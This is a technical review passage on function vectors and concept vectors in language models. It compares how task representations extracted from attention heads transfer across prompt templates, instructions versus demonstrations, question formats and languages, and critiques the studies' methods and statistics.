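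Similarity among the vectors from a task's eight prompts is also poor evidence that they make the model perform the task. Nadaf measured how much of the variation among the vectors lay along one shared direction. The share was highest for spelling words backwards, at 80% on average, but the vectors for that task mostly didn't work.

### Why the decoded words differ from Todd's

Nadaf also decoded the vectors into tokens and got fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", even for plurals and past tenses, where steering accuracy exceeded 0.90. Almost none of the top 50 tokens were correct answers. The vector for "first letter" was a partial exception, since about 82% of its top tokens were single characters. Nadaf concludes that the vectors hold instructions for a computation rather than directions towards answers.

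Todd and colleagues had decoded plural nouns from their plural vector and past-tense verbs from their past-tense vector. The two results need not conflict, because the vectors come from different procedures. Todd's vector sums the full outputs of attention heads, including whatever the prompts share. If Nadaf's negative prompts contain incorrect demonstrations with the same kinds of answer, the subtraction removes most of the answer vocabulary. The layers also differ. Nadaf's vectors work best in early layers, where, as Nadaf acknowledges in the preprint, the model's final decoder may not be able to read the hidden state. One would therefore expect meaningless fragments whether or not the vector encodes an abstract relation.

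Nadaf applied the decoder to every layer of ordinary zero-shot runs and counted how often the correct answer appeared among the top ten tokens. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although decoding failed at every layer. But Nadaf counts successes generously, including category names in base Llama, where the average steering accuracy of 0.085 is below the paper's own threshold of 0.10.

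### Prompts that already name the task

Nadaf interprets the null result for style as evidence that the vectors capture an abstract instruction. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the target prompts already specify the task. Nadaf describes every template as containing a word specific to its task, such as "antonym" or "capital", though a few only imply the task, like "Yesterday I {X}, so I" for the past tense. The model can therefore infer the relation from the prompt, as its accuracy of 0.46 on antonyms without a vector confirms.

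The vector may then contribute something other than the relation. Without a vector, base Llama scored only 0.08 on prompts such as "The capital of France is", but five demonstrations raised its score to 0.84, so the model evidently already contained the capitals. It may have scored low because it didn't give the name immediately, since Nadaf allows only five new tokens for the answer. A vector that made answers short and direct could produce much of the gain, and it would transfer well between templates that all name the task.

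Inserting a vector from another task would help distinguish these two explanations. If the plural vector also raised the share of correct capitals, the gain would come from the form of the answer. Nadaf's baselines, which are prompts with no vector and prompts with five demonstrations, can't distinguish them. Todd's 20 templates change less of the wording, but they test abstraction better because none of them names the task.

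The choice of settings also inflates the scores. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over layers and scaling factors. The computing budget in the preprint implies 16 layers and eight scaling factors, or 128 settings for each pair of templates. The accuracies for individual templates are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 test words. Suppose that an English-to-Spanish vector did nothing, so that the true accuracy stayed at 0.56. The standard error of a single score would be

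$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

The highest of 128 independent scores would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value, at roughly 0.74. The real settings share the same test words, so their scores are far from independent and the inflation must be smaller. It would also be smaller if Nadaf chose one setting for all pairs of a task, but the preprint is ambiguous about this. Still, the English-to-Spanish transfer score of 0.656 is only about 0.10 above the baseline, and picking the highest-scoring setting could account for part of that difference.

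Selecting among settings also weakens the claim that steering almost never does harm. Nadaf reports that accuracy fell below the zero-shot baseline in at most 1% of cases, but with so many settings to choose from, one will usually leave the output almost unchanged. The results for antonyms, plurals and capitals are too large to be explained this way. They show that a vector still works when the prompt is reworded, but they are weaker evidence that the vector supplies the relation.

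### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

All the vectors discussed so far came from prompts with demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) replaced the demonstrations with a written instruction such as "Reverse the semantic meaning". If a model represents a task the same way however it learns what the task is, this instruction and a list of antonym pairs should produce the same vector.

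They adapted Todd's method as follows:

1. They gave a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, some worked examples of a task and asked it to write instructions for that task. Repeating this gave up to about 200 short instructions and a similar number of longer ones.
2. For each model under study, they kept the five instructions that worked best. They collected 100 prompts that the model answered correctly, each with one of these instructions followed by a query, and averaged the output of every attention head at the last token.
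3. They replaced the instruction with text that gives no information about the task. In these uninformative prompts they restored one head at a time to its average from step 2 and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer.
4. They took the 20 heads with the largest average effect and summed their mean outputs, which gave the instruction function vector.

Step 3 needed a new idea. Todd could spoil a set of demonstrations by shuffling the answers, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. The score is otherwise the same indirect effect as in Todd's method. It depends on the choice of uninformative text, so the researchers used three kinds:

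- Random token sequences about as probable, under the model, as the real instruction. For "Create an opposing term", one of these was "cabbage(path_info ===".
- Fragments of Wikipedia text of similar length and probability, such as "The adult cattle egret".
- Instructions for other tasks, such as "Provide the plural version".

Random tokens and Wikipedia fragments give no sign of a task, so with these baselines a head could score well by signalling only that a task is present. An instruction for another task already gives that signal, so a head has to restore something specific to the right task. Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over all three baselines and both instruction lengths. The top heads differed little between conditions, though one baseline gave a somewhat different set from the other two.

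They then added the vector a third of the way through the model, using zero-shot prompts that contained only "Q:", the query and "A:". Across about 50 tasks, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instruction-tuned 3B and 8B Llama models scored 83% and 85% when the prompt included the instruction itself, so the vector recovers much of the instruction's effect but not all of it. Because nothing in the target prompt names the task, this is stronger evidence than Nadaf's that a vector can supply the relation.

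However, how well the vectors worked depended on the target prompt. Vectors from demonstrations did best when the target prompt contained shuffled demonstrations, and vectors from instructions did best in zero-shot prompts. Both did worse when the settings were swapped, and the drop was larger for instruction vectors. This may be partly because demonstration heads were selected for their ability to correct misleading pairs, which was not required of instruction heads.

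### Shared heads and mixed vectors

The 20 best attention heads for demonstrations and the 20 best for instructions had 7 in common in each of the two Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in each of the two Llama-3.1-8B models. Most of the heads on each list are different, but both overlaps are at least ten times what chance would give. These counts fit Davidson and colleagues' description of the mechanisms as partly overlapping.

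Demonstration heads also had larger individual effects. In the four main models, the average score of the top 20 heads was 2.2 to 4.8 times higher for demonstrations than for instructions. This suggests that the models spread information from instructions over more heads. If so, the top 20 capture less of that information and the cut-off after the 20th head is more arbitrary, so the count of shared heads may understate how much the two mechanisms have in common.

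The researchers next built mixed vectors. Building a function vector involves choosing which heads to use and which prompts to average their outputs over. Normally both steps use the same kind of prompt. A mixed vector might instead use the heads selected with instructions but average their outputs over demonstration prompts, or the reverse. If both kinds of prompt used the same mechanism, the two mixtures should work about equally well.

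Both mixtures did worse than the ordinary vectors. In most tests, instruction heads with outputs from demonstrations beat demonstration heads with outputs from instructions. The exception was base models with shuffled demonstrations in the target prompt. Vectors built from heads unrelated to either list, or from the heads with the lowest scores, did no better than using no vector, so the mixtures carried some task information. Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions rely on heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. They consider learning from demonstrations the more basic ability.

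The accuracy comparison can't establish this, because the two mixtures differ in both choices at once. Demonstration outputs may simply be more effective, whatever heads they come from. The researchers' other evidence is a set of average causal effects, given here in thousandths of a unit of probability:

| Model | Demonstration prompts: demonstration heads | Demonstration prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: demonstration heads |
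|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.6 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

Davidson and colleagues compare the effect of instruction heads in demonstration prompts with that of demonstration heads in instruction prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction heads have an effect of 2.9 and the demonstration heads only 1.8, and the other models show the same pattern. But effects are generally larger in demonstration prompts, at least among the best heads, and the order reverses when each effect is divided by that of the heads selected for the same kind of prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, instruction heads reach 21% of the effect of demonstration heads in demonstration prompts (2.9 out of 13.9), while demonstration heads reach 50% of the effect of instruction heads in instruction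 prompts (1.8 out of 3.6). The reversal holds in all four models, though the difference is small in the instruction-tuned 8B model (25% against 28%).

The researchers considered differences of scale and point out that the median effect over all heads is higher for instructions, so demonstration prompts don't raise every score. But the median head has almost no effect in either setting, at most about 0.01 in the units of the table, so it gives little evidence about the scale for the top 20. The asymmetry is therefore uncertain and depends on whether absolute or relative effects are the right measure. The finding that most top heads differ doesn't depend on this choice of measure.

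### Adding both vectors

If demonstrations and instructions give the model different information, adding both vectors should help more than adding either one. Davidson and colleagues added both at the same layer, and this worked better than either vector alone in every main model except base Llama-3.1-8B. The two vectors didn't seem to interfere with each other, although the researchers had extracted them separately.

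The researchers also added the same vector twice, because a larger addition might help regardless of its content. For some models and target prompts, this worked about as well as adding two different vectors, and occasionally better. The advantage of two different vectors was clearer when the researchers chose the best layer for each model, and when they tested vectors in the kind of prompt that suited those vectors less. They conclude that some of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention, but they don't determine how much.

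Doubling a vector is an imperfect control for strength. If two vectors have the same length $r$ and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, then

$$\lVert u + v \rVert = r\sqrt{2 + 2c}, \qquad \lVert 2u \rVert = 2r$$

If the two vectors are at right angles, their sum has length $1.41r$, so the doubled vector is about 40% longer. Doubling could overshoot the best strength and make the combination look better than it is. A fairer comparison would tune the scaling factor of each single vector and of the combination on separate data. Until someone does this, joint addition is only moderate evidence that the vectors carry different information about the task.

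### The effect of post-training

Instruction vectors worked much better in models that had gone through post-training, the stages that turn a next-word predictor into an assistant. OLMo-2's developers released a 7B model after every stage, so the stages can be compared. Demonstration vectors worked in all four versions. Instruction vectors were weakest in the base model and improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses. They improved again after preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

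Post-training made the instruction vector more effective but hardly changed how well the OLMo model performed these simple tasks from an instruction. With the five best instructions in the prompt and no vector added, the base model answered 82.4% of queries correctly and the final model 83.6%. These accuracies don't support the explanation that base models can't follow instructions. Post-training may have concentrated the task information in fewer heads, or moved it to a depth where adding the vector works better. In the Llama models, the heads that appeared only on the instruction list were in earlier layers after post-training, at almost the same depth as the demonstration heads. The number of shared heads stayed the same.

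Part of the gap may arise because the researchers added both kinds of vector at the same depth in the main tests. In base Llama-3.1-8B, they used layer 11 of 32, but the best layer was 15 for instruction vectors and 8 for demonstration vectors. The main results therefore exaggerate the weakness of instruction vectors in that model. When the researchers used the best layers instead, all accuracies rose but the general pattern stayed the same.

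Davidson and colleagues also inserted the instruction vectors of post-trained models into the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy came close to what the same vectors achieved in the post-trained versions. In the Llama-3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Where the transfer works, the base model can evidently use a good instruction vector even though its own activations yield a poor one. The two models have different weights, but they are closely related, since the post-trained model started as a copy of the base model.

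### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Nadaf concludes that function vectors capture an abstract instruction, independent of style. Davidson and colleagues conclude that different ways of presenting a task do not produce a common representation. They disagree less than it seems, because they changed different parts of the prompt. Nadaf always extracted vectors from demonstrations and varied the words around them. Davidson and colleagues kept the same "Q:" and "A:" template and varied whether the model learned the task from demonstrations or from an instruction. A vector could keep working when the prompt changes from "The opposite of tall is" to "antonym(tall) =" and still depend on demonstrations.

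The two studies also measured different things. Nadaf inserted a vector into a new template and recorded the model's answers, while Davidson and colleagues mainly examined which heads produce the vector. By Nadaf's standard, the instruction vectors of Davidson and colleagues transfer too, because they induce the task in a prompt that contains no instruction. Nadaf's vectors could come from different heads in every template, but his study could not have detected this because each head's contribution can't be identified from a whole hidden state.

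Different heads can write the same vector, so a small overlap between the lists doesn't rule out a common representation in the residual stream. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method didn't find one but can't prove that none exists. Their study is also limited because it used one random seed for each setting, models of at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly simple tasks with short answers.

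A more direct comparison would extract vectors from demonstrations and from instructions with the same method, insert both into the same target prompts, and tune the layer and strength for each on separate words. The target prompts must not name the task, and inserting vectors from other tasks would show how much of the gain comes from the answer format. The correct output would still be the same word in every prompt. Multiple-choice questions would change it to a letter, so a vector that only makes "short" more likely would not be enough.

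## Open-ended and multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions can also test antonyms. In a typical prompt, the query is "unveil", the options are (a) optional, (b) mild, (c) con and (d) conceal, and the correct answer is "(d)". The relation is the same as in the open-ended pair "hot → cold", but the model only has to give a letter, and the opposite is already in the prompt. If a task vector held only the relation, an antonym vector from multiple-choice questions would match one from open-ended pairs.

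Two papers from the University of Amsterdam tested whether task vectors carry over between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) covered a few relations in two Llama models, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extended this to seven relations and four models. In both, function vectors changed sharply with the type of question. The researchers therefore also built concept vectors, which sum the outputs of attention heads that represent a relation similarly in every format.

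### Representational similarity analysis

To find such heads, the researchers used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It compares prompts by how similar a head's outputs are, so it doesn't require knowing what each number in an output means.

Suppose there are four prompts, which ask for an antonym or a category ("apple → fruit") in open-ended or multiple-choice form. The researchers run the model on each prompt, record one head's output at the last token and compute the cosine for every pair of prompts. With invented numbers, the similarity matrix for one head could look like this:

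| | Antonym, open | Antonym, choice | Category, open | Category, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Antonym, choice | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Category, open | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Category, choice | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

A second matrix, the design matrix, has a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's concept score is the rank correlation between the two matrices over all distinct pairs:

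$$\text{concept score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\left(S_{\ell j},\, D\right)$$

Here $S_{\ell j}$ is the similarity matrix of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, $D$ is the design matrix, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the values. In the example, the two pairs that share a relation have the highest cosines of the six (0.7 and 0.6), so the score is 0.83. This is the maximum for this design, because the ties among the ones and zeros in $D$ keep the correlation below 1. The head's format score uses a design matrix with a 1 for each pair of the same question type, and is 0 in this example.

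Take a second head whose cosines are 0.9 and 0.8 for pairs with the same question type, 0.2 and 0.1 for pairs with the same relation, and 0.05 and 0 for pairs that share neither. Its scores are reversed, at 0 for concept and 0.83 for format. Yet the head carries information about the relation, since its outputs for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are more alike when the relation is the same. A head can therefore have a low concept score even when the relation affects its output, because the format affects it more.

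### Stable antonyms, unstable "next"

In the 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues tested the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 on antonyms, categories and translation. They presented each relation in open-ended prompts in two languages and in multiple-choice prompts. They built concept vectors from the three heads with the highest concept scores. Vectors for the same relation had a mean cosine of about 0.8 between the two languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

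Function vectors from the same prompts grouped by relation for open-ended questions in both languages, but those for multiple-choice questions all formed one group regardless of relation. The attention heads used to build these vectors were most sensitive to whether the model had to copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from memory.

The concept score rose along with accuracy up to about five demonstrations in the prompt and then levelled off. With one demonstration, the concept vectors grouped mainly by surface form, but with two they already grouped more by relation. The vectors could represent the right relation even when the model answered incorrectly, so Opiełka and colleagues describe them as detectors of the relation, whose output later layers may or may not use.

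No head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next", compared with a maximum of 0.75 for the verbal relations. One form of these tasks used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday". The other two used strings of letters or words containing a star, and the answer was the item just before or after the star. In ". big mask . * control . house", the next item is "control". Despite the low head scores, the 70B model answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the star questions correctly, so it can do the tasks without any shared representation that this method detects.

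The researchers link the missing representation to failures on letter-string puzzles. In a typical puzzle, "abc" becomes "abd" and the model must work out what "ghi" becomes. Out of 20 prompts per alphabet, the 70B model solved seven (35%) with the normal alphabet, two (10%) with two letters permuted, one (5%) with five permuted and none with ten or twenty. With an alphabet of symbols it solved three (15%), where chance was 10%.

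The list and star tasks also may not involve the same relation. The model has to recall the day after Monday, but it can copy the word after a star from the prompt. A model won't necessarily treat the two tasks alike just because English uses "next" for both. Within familiar lists, Todd and colleagues did find separate vectors for "next" and "previous" that moved GPT-J's answers in opposite directions. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also miss a relation that the model encodes nonlinearly.

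### Seven relations and two rankings of heads

The 2026 paper covers seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect ("rain → wet"), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appears in open-ended English, open-ended French and English multiple choice, with 50 prompts per combination and 1,050 in total. Open-ended prompts have five demonstrations and multiple-choice prompts have three. The models are Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

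Opiełka and colleagues ranked every attention head in two ways:

- For function vectors, they used the average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues had done, but averaged it over all three formats instead of open-ended English alone. Their corrupted prompts paired the answers with unrelated inputs ("House → Cold, Eagle → Small").
- For concept vectors, they used the concept score. The 1,050 prompts form 550,725 pairs, and 78,225 of these share a relation. About a third of the pairs that share a relation also share a format, so a head can gain some of its score without any similarity across formats.

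They then summed the outputs of the top heads on each list. In Llama 70B, with five heads per vector, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Among prompts of the same question type, the mean cosine was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though their mean cosine of 0.55 shows that they also keep some information about the format.

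That concept vectors have higher concept scores is no surprise, because the researchers chose the heads for exactly this property on the same prompts. The comparison of the two lists is more informative. This table shows how many heads appear on both, with the number expected by chance calculated from the size of each model:

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
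|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

The top heads on the two lists are almost entirely different, but the overlap among the top 100 is about three to seven times what is expected by chance. Some of this overlap may arise because both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers. Most heads also have an indirect effect close to zero, so their order further down the lists means little.

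The gap between question types may arise because the model answers open-ended questions with a word and multiple-choice questions with a letter. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues wrote multiple-choice prompts that list the options without letters and require the word itself as the answer. The function vectors still grouped by question type, so the letters are not the cause. But these prompts still contain the answer, and the 2025 paper had found that the heads are sensitive to whether the answer appears in the prompt.

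A model could also answer the multiple-choice questions without identifying the relation. The wrong options are random answers from the same dataset, so usually only one option has anything to do with the query. For "minute", the options are "conservative", "hour", "retail" and "awake", and a model could pick "hour" as the most closely related word without working out that the task is about opposites. The same shortcut would work for all seven relations. If the model uses it, there is little reason to expect a vector from these prompts to contain the relation. Including a synonym among the options for an antonym question would rule the shortcut out.

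### Two competing tasks in one prompt

To test whether the vectors affect answers, the researchers used prompts with two conflicting tasks, such as this one from Opiełka and colleagues' conference poster: "rich → poor, pretty → ugly, funny → boring, fast → rapide, strong → fort, start →". The first three demonstrations give antonyms and the last two translate into French. Without a vector, the models tend to continue with French. The researchers add a vector to try to make them return to the first task and answer "end".

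The researchers added a vector to the residual stream at the last token and measured how much the probability of the intended answer changed, averaged over 100 prompts per relation. Each vector came from English open-ended prompts, which match the target prompt, or from French or multiple-choice prompts, which test transfer.

Function vectors from English open-ended prompts usually gave the largest gains, while those from French or multiple-choice prompts often did much worse. Concept vectors gave smaller gains, but their effect was more often positive in all three formats. They did better than in the 2025 paper, where vectors of both kinds from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. The later study used more relations to choose heads and tuned the number of heads, and either change could explain the improvement.

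The query "salty" shows what happens to individual words in Llama 70B. With no vector, the model gives 49% to "sa", the first piece of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rises most, in percentage points:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
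| French, open-ended | su +31, dou +27, frais +5, fade +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The French function vector carries the relation, but it also carries the language of its source prompts. "Su" and "dou" are probably the first pieces of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", while "frais" means "fresh" and "fade" means "bland". The main measure counts only the English antonym as correct, so a French antonym counts as a failure.

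The multiple-choice function vector is harder to interpret. In the paper's sample prompt, the vector is extracted right after the opening bracket, where the model should next produce a letter. Yet the vector mostly raises the probability of the bracket instead of a letter. It seems to induce the multiple-choice style of answering, which begins with a bracket when the prompt has not supplied one. The test covers only the first token, so it can't show whether an antonym would have followed.

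The strength of the intervention may also matter. For each model, the researchers report one scaling factor, 10 or 15, which gave the best average effect across formats on antonym prompts. In the 2025 paper, function vectors worked best with no scaling and concept vectors with a factor of 10. Those function vectors summed 20 or 100 heads instead of at most five, so the factors are not directly comparable. But if a factor of 10 is too strong for function vectors, it could exaggerate the traces of format in them. Tuning the factor separately for each kind of vector would show whether it does.

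The researchers also compared the model's whole distribution over next tokens after inserting vectors from different formats:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(x \mid v_{\text{other}}) \,\|\, p(x \mid v_{\text{same}})\,\right]$$

Here $v_{\text{same}}$ comes from prompts in the same format as the target and $v_{\text{other}}$ from prompts in a different format. The divergence is 0 when both vectors have the same effect. It was lower for concept vectors than for function vectors in all four models, and the difference was largest for multiple choice. However, weak vectors also tend to have a low divergence, because it is 0 for two vectors with no effect. In the "salty" example the concept vectors are nearly as strong as the function vectors, so weakness can't explain the whole difference.

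### The Spanish tests

Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, even though the target prompts contained no Spanish. This happened mainly in the larger models. It suggests that function vectors carry a general signal for a foreign language, which may matter for translation vectors too. Concept vectors barely changed the probability of French answers.

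A stronger test of the concept vectors reversed the languages. The target prompts mixed Spanish antonyms ("norte → sur") with translations from Spanish into English ("probablemente → probable"). For the query "vivo" (alive), the intended answer was "muerto" (dead). If a concept vector from English prompts represented "English antonym", it should have favoured "dead". Opiełka and colleagues report that it moved the model towards the Spanish antonym. Both kinds of vector had smaller effects than in the original test.

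This is the best evidence in either paper that a concept vector separates the relation from the language. But the prompts already contain Spanish antonyms, so the vector only has to strengthen a task that is already in the prompt. It might also work by weakening the competing translation task. Inserting a concept vector for plurals would help distinguish these explanations, because a plural vector that only weakened translation would favour antonyms as much as the antonym vector does.

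### What nearly orthogonal vectors can still share

Opiełka and colleagues conclude from the low cosine similarities that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym". They argue that a shared relation should occupy the same linear subspace in every format, and that cosine similarity would detect it. But cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so a large format component can hide a small shared one.

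Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part, with all the different parts at right angles to one another. The antonym vectors from the two question types are $u = f + r$ and $v = g + r$, where $f$ and $g$ are the format parts and $r$ is exactly the same in both. If $f$ and $g$ each have a squared length of 9 and $r$ has a squared length of 1, then

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{r \cdot r}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} = \frac{1}{10} = 0.1$$

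Two vectors for different relations in the same format have a cosine of 0.9. This is close to the pattern in Llama 70B, where the mean cosine was 0.90 within a question type and vectors for one relation were nearly orthogonal across types. The reported similarities are therefore compatible with a relation component that is identical in both formats, but they rule out that the whole function vector stays the same or that the relation makes up most of it.

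The researchers looked for a shared component by dividing up the heads. Three heads in Llama 70B ranked in the top ten for all three formats, and six ranked there only for multiple choice. If the format signal came only from the six, the three common heads should have represented antonyms similarly in every format. Their outputs grouped by relation within multiple-choice prompts but were nearly orthogonal across question types. This shows that format and relation are mixed within individual heads. This result doesn't test the sum above, because a single head's output can also be the sum of a format part and a relation part. A direct test would subtract each format's average vector over all seven relations and compare what remains.

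Other work suggests that the useful part of an activation can be small. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, copied only selected dimensions of the residual stream from clean prompts into corrupted ones. In Llama-3-8B, copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy on a set of factual relations. Copying all the other dimensions restored none of it. The cosine between two whole hidden states would mostly reflect the dimensions that restored no accuracy. The result concerns hidden states, though, and function vectors already leave out much of what a hidden state contains.

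Opiełka's own cross-format patching gives more direct evidence of sharing. The researchers took each head's mean output from clean prompts in one format and patched it into corrupted prompts in another. These are the results for Llama 70B:

| Source format | Target format | Largest effect of one head | Function-vector heads among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, open | English, open | 0.41 | 4 |
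| Multiple choice | English, open | 0.23 | 3 |
| English, open | French, open | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | French, open | 0.12 | 4 |
| English, open | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French, open | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

No concept-vector head reached the best five in any direction.

An output from multiple-choice prompts can thus raise the probability of the correct English word by 0.23, as much as an English output does in French prompts. The open-ended run can use something in that output, whatever the cosine between the formats. What it uses may not be the specific relation, since a signal to choose a closely related word would also favour "dirty" after "clean". The trace of the multiple-choice format evidently does not prevent the effect when the output is at natural strength and the demonstrations show single-word answers.

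Patching from open-ended prompts to multiple-choice prompts has almost no effect. Open-ended outputs may lack information about how to choose among options, or the multiple-choice task may depend on many heads that each contribute little. Patching from one multiple-choice prompt to another would provide a useful comparison. If the largest effect there is also around 0.02, the low figures can't be used to judge transfer.

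### Whether concept heads affect the answer

Concept vectors do badly when the target prompt has no demonstrations. In the 2025 paper, antonym function vectors reached about 50% zero-shot accuracy in Llama 8B and 58% in Llama 70B, while concept vectors reached 14% and 2%. The 2026 paper also found that concept vectors had minimal zero-shot effects. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one already present in the prompt. They add that concept heads do not appear to drive the model's behaviour in ordinary in-context learning, since patching never identified them.

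Patching restores one head at a time, so it can miss heads that matter only as a group. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested heads in groups. The model had to complete an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA followed by B, with words or symbols in place of the letters. The researchers ranked heads by indirect effect and by concept score, with the pattern as the concept. Then, in 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, they set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, starting at the top of each list.

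Removing the heads with the highest indirect effects lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. Removing the heads with the highest concept scores lowered it by up to 20.7 points more than random removal. Averaged over the first 30% of heads removed, both methods lowered accuracy more than random removal in every model. Heads with high concept scores, which represent a pattern across formats, therefore seem to matter for performance, though less than heads with high indirect effects.

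The evidence for a separate role is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The 20.7-point loss came after removing 19.5% of all heads, or about 1,000 in a model the size of Llama 70B. A set that large probably includes many heads that also rank high by indirect effect. The random sets had the same number of heads but were not matched by layer, so part of the loss could come from which layers the concept heads are in. Completing a pattern is also a different task from finding an antonym, so results on one may not hold for the other.

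A task representation can apparently be shared across prompts and also work without demonstrations. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, selected heads by decoding their outputs into words. For antonym prompts, some heads gave words like "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the task instead of answering it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations across 17 tasks. Scaling the heads' average outputs and patching them into zero-shot prompts recovered between 10% and 90% of task performance. Outputs from a related task did not have the same effect.

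These heads differ from function-vector heads, and the study compares instructions with demonstrations rather than question types. The criterion is also lenient, because a head qualifies if one of its ten top words describes the task in at least 10% of prompts. Still, the result makes it harder to conclude that heads that represent a task similarly across prompts are generally not the ones that cause the model to perform it. The weak zero-shot effect of concept vectors may instead come from how the researchers chose the heads. They looked for heads that separate all seven relations at once, which they acknowledge could exclude a head that represents only one.

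### Invariance, equivariance and two hypotheses

Opiełka and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of vector in terms of invariance and equivariance. When someone rotates a photograph of a cat, the label "cat" stays the same, so it is invariant. An arrow that points to the cat's head turns with the picture, so it is equivariant. If $V(x)$ is the vector from a prompt $x$, and $t$ changes the prompt's format but not its relation, the two properties are

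$$V(t(x)) = V(x) \quad \text{(invariance)}, \qquad V(t(x)) = M_t\, V(x) \quad \text{(equivariance)}$$

where $M_t$ is a fixed transformation for that change of format. Concept vectors come closer to invariance, since all three versions raise "sweet". Function vectors adapt to their source, so French prompts give French antonyms and multiple-choice prompts give a bracket. The researchers suggest that models of in-context learning should therefore treat the function vector as depending on both the task and the format.

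Function vectors are strictly equivariant only if a change of format transforms the vectors for antonyms, plurals and every other relation in the same way. The steering results show that the vectors' effects change with format, but not that one rule describes the change for every relation. To test this, researchers could estimate the transformation from six relations and use it to predict the vector for the seventh.

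*From Stories to Features* (2026) studies a different kind of vector, which represents a concept in contrast to its opposite. Changing the prompt format moved the vectors for 1,036 concepts in similar directions. Ten directions accounted for 71 to 75% of the movement, compared with 0.2 to 0.3% expected from random movement. If function vectors behave similarly, a low cosine similarity between formats could reflect a predictable shift, and subtracting that shift would reveal how the vectors are related. However, the concept vectors do not induce tasks, so this result is only suggestive.

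It remains unclear how the two sets of heads work together, and Opiełka and colleagues offer two hypotheses. In the first, concept heads detect the relation and function-vector heads carry it out. This would explain why concept vectors can represent the right relation when the model's answer is wrong, and why they help only when the prompt contains the relation. In the second, the two sets work independently, and the concept heads are a backup that makes little difference while the function-vector heads work. As evidence for this, they cite the similar layers of the two sets, the lack of patching effects in concept heads, and the mostly separate heads that Davidson and colleagues found for instructions and demonstrations.

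Concept heads and function-vector heads are in similar layers, but this does little to distinguish between the two hypotheses. Although heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't pass information to each other, a concept head could still influence a function-vector head a few layers later. Removing concept heads hurts performance on the pattern task, which is evidence against their being a backup that is idle in normal use, unless the damage comes from heads on both lists.

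Removing only the concept heads and recording the outputs of the function-vector heads would test the first hypothesis directly. If execution depends on detection, those outputs should lose information about the relation. If the concept heads are a backup, the outputs should hardly change, and removing the concept heads should do the most damage after the function-vector heads have been removed.

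## Transfer between languages

An antonym function vector from French prompts made Llama 70B favour French opposites, although the intended answers were English. Both the relation and the language carried over to the new prompt. This result involves two questions. One is whether a relation shown in one language still works in another, so that a vector from "hot → cold" makes a model answer "petit" after the French word "grand". In translation, the language is part of the task, so the other question is whether a vector from English-to-French pairs also helps a model translate into German or Hindi.

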